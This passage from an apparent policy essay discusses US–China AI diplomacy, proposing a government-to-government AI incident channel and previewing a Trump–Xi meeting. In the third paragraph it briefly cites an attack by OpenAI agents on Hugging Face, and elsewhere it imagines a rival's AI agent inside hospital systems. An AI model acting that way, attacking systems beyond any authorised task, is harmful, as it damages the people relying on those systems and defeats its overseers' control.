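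Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the two countries can agree on. He thinks cooperation is difficult because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. Chan thinks Trump feels freer to approve talks because he is confident that the United States is ahead, but Chan expects no grand bargain or arms control treaty for the foreseeable future.

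Both are probably right about a treaty, which would require each side to accept limits on its best models and find a way to check the other's. An incident channel would require much less, since neither government would have to slow down, and each would want the warning if the other's AI agent were in its hospital systems. Their rivalry is another reason to build one, because rivals are more likely than friendly countries to mistake an accident for an attack. Triolo thinks such a channel could remain useful when tensions are high, provided it protects sensitive information.

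Recent incidents probably did at least as much as the rivalry to bring about the talks. Bessent's comments in May came soon after Anthropic announced Mythos, and the September agreement followed the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face. KJZZ reports that Trump replaced his cyber director because of growing technology outages in the United States, shortly before he announced the joint guardrails. Trump had claimed much the same lead over China two months earlier, when he rejected a slowdown, so his view of the race can't explain the change.

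Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Their trade truce expires on 10 January, and AsiaOne expects its future and the planned tariff cuts to be on the agenda. AI could easily get only a few minutes of discussion and another general promise. But the two governments could name an office at each end of the channel and send a test message without waiting for a trade deal. If Beijing kept putting off even these steps, Kuo's explanation would look much stronger. If Washington were responsible for the delay, it too would need to explain why.
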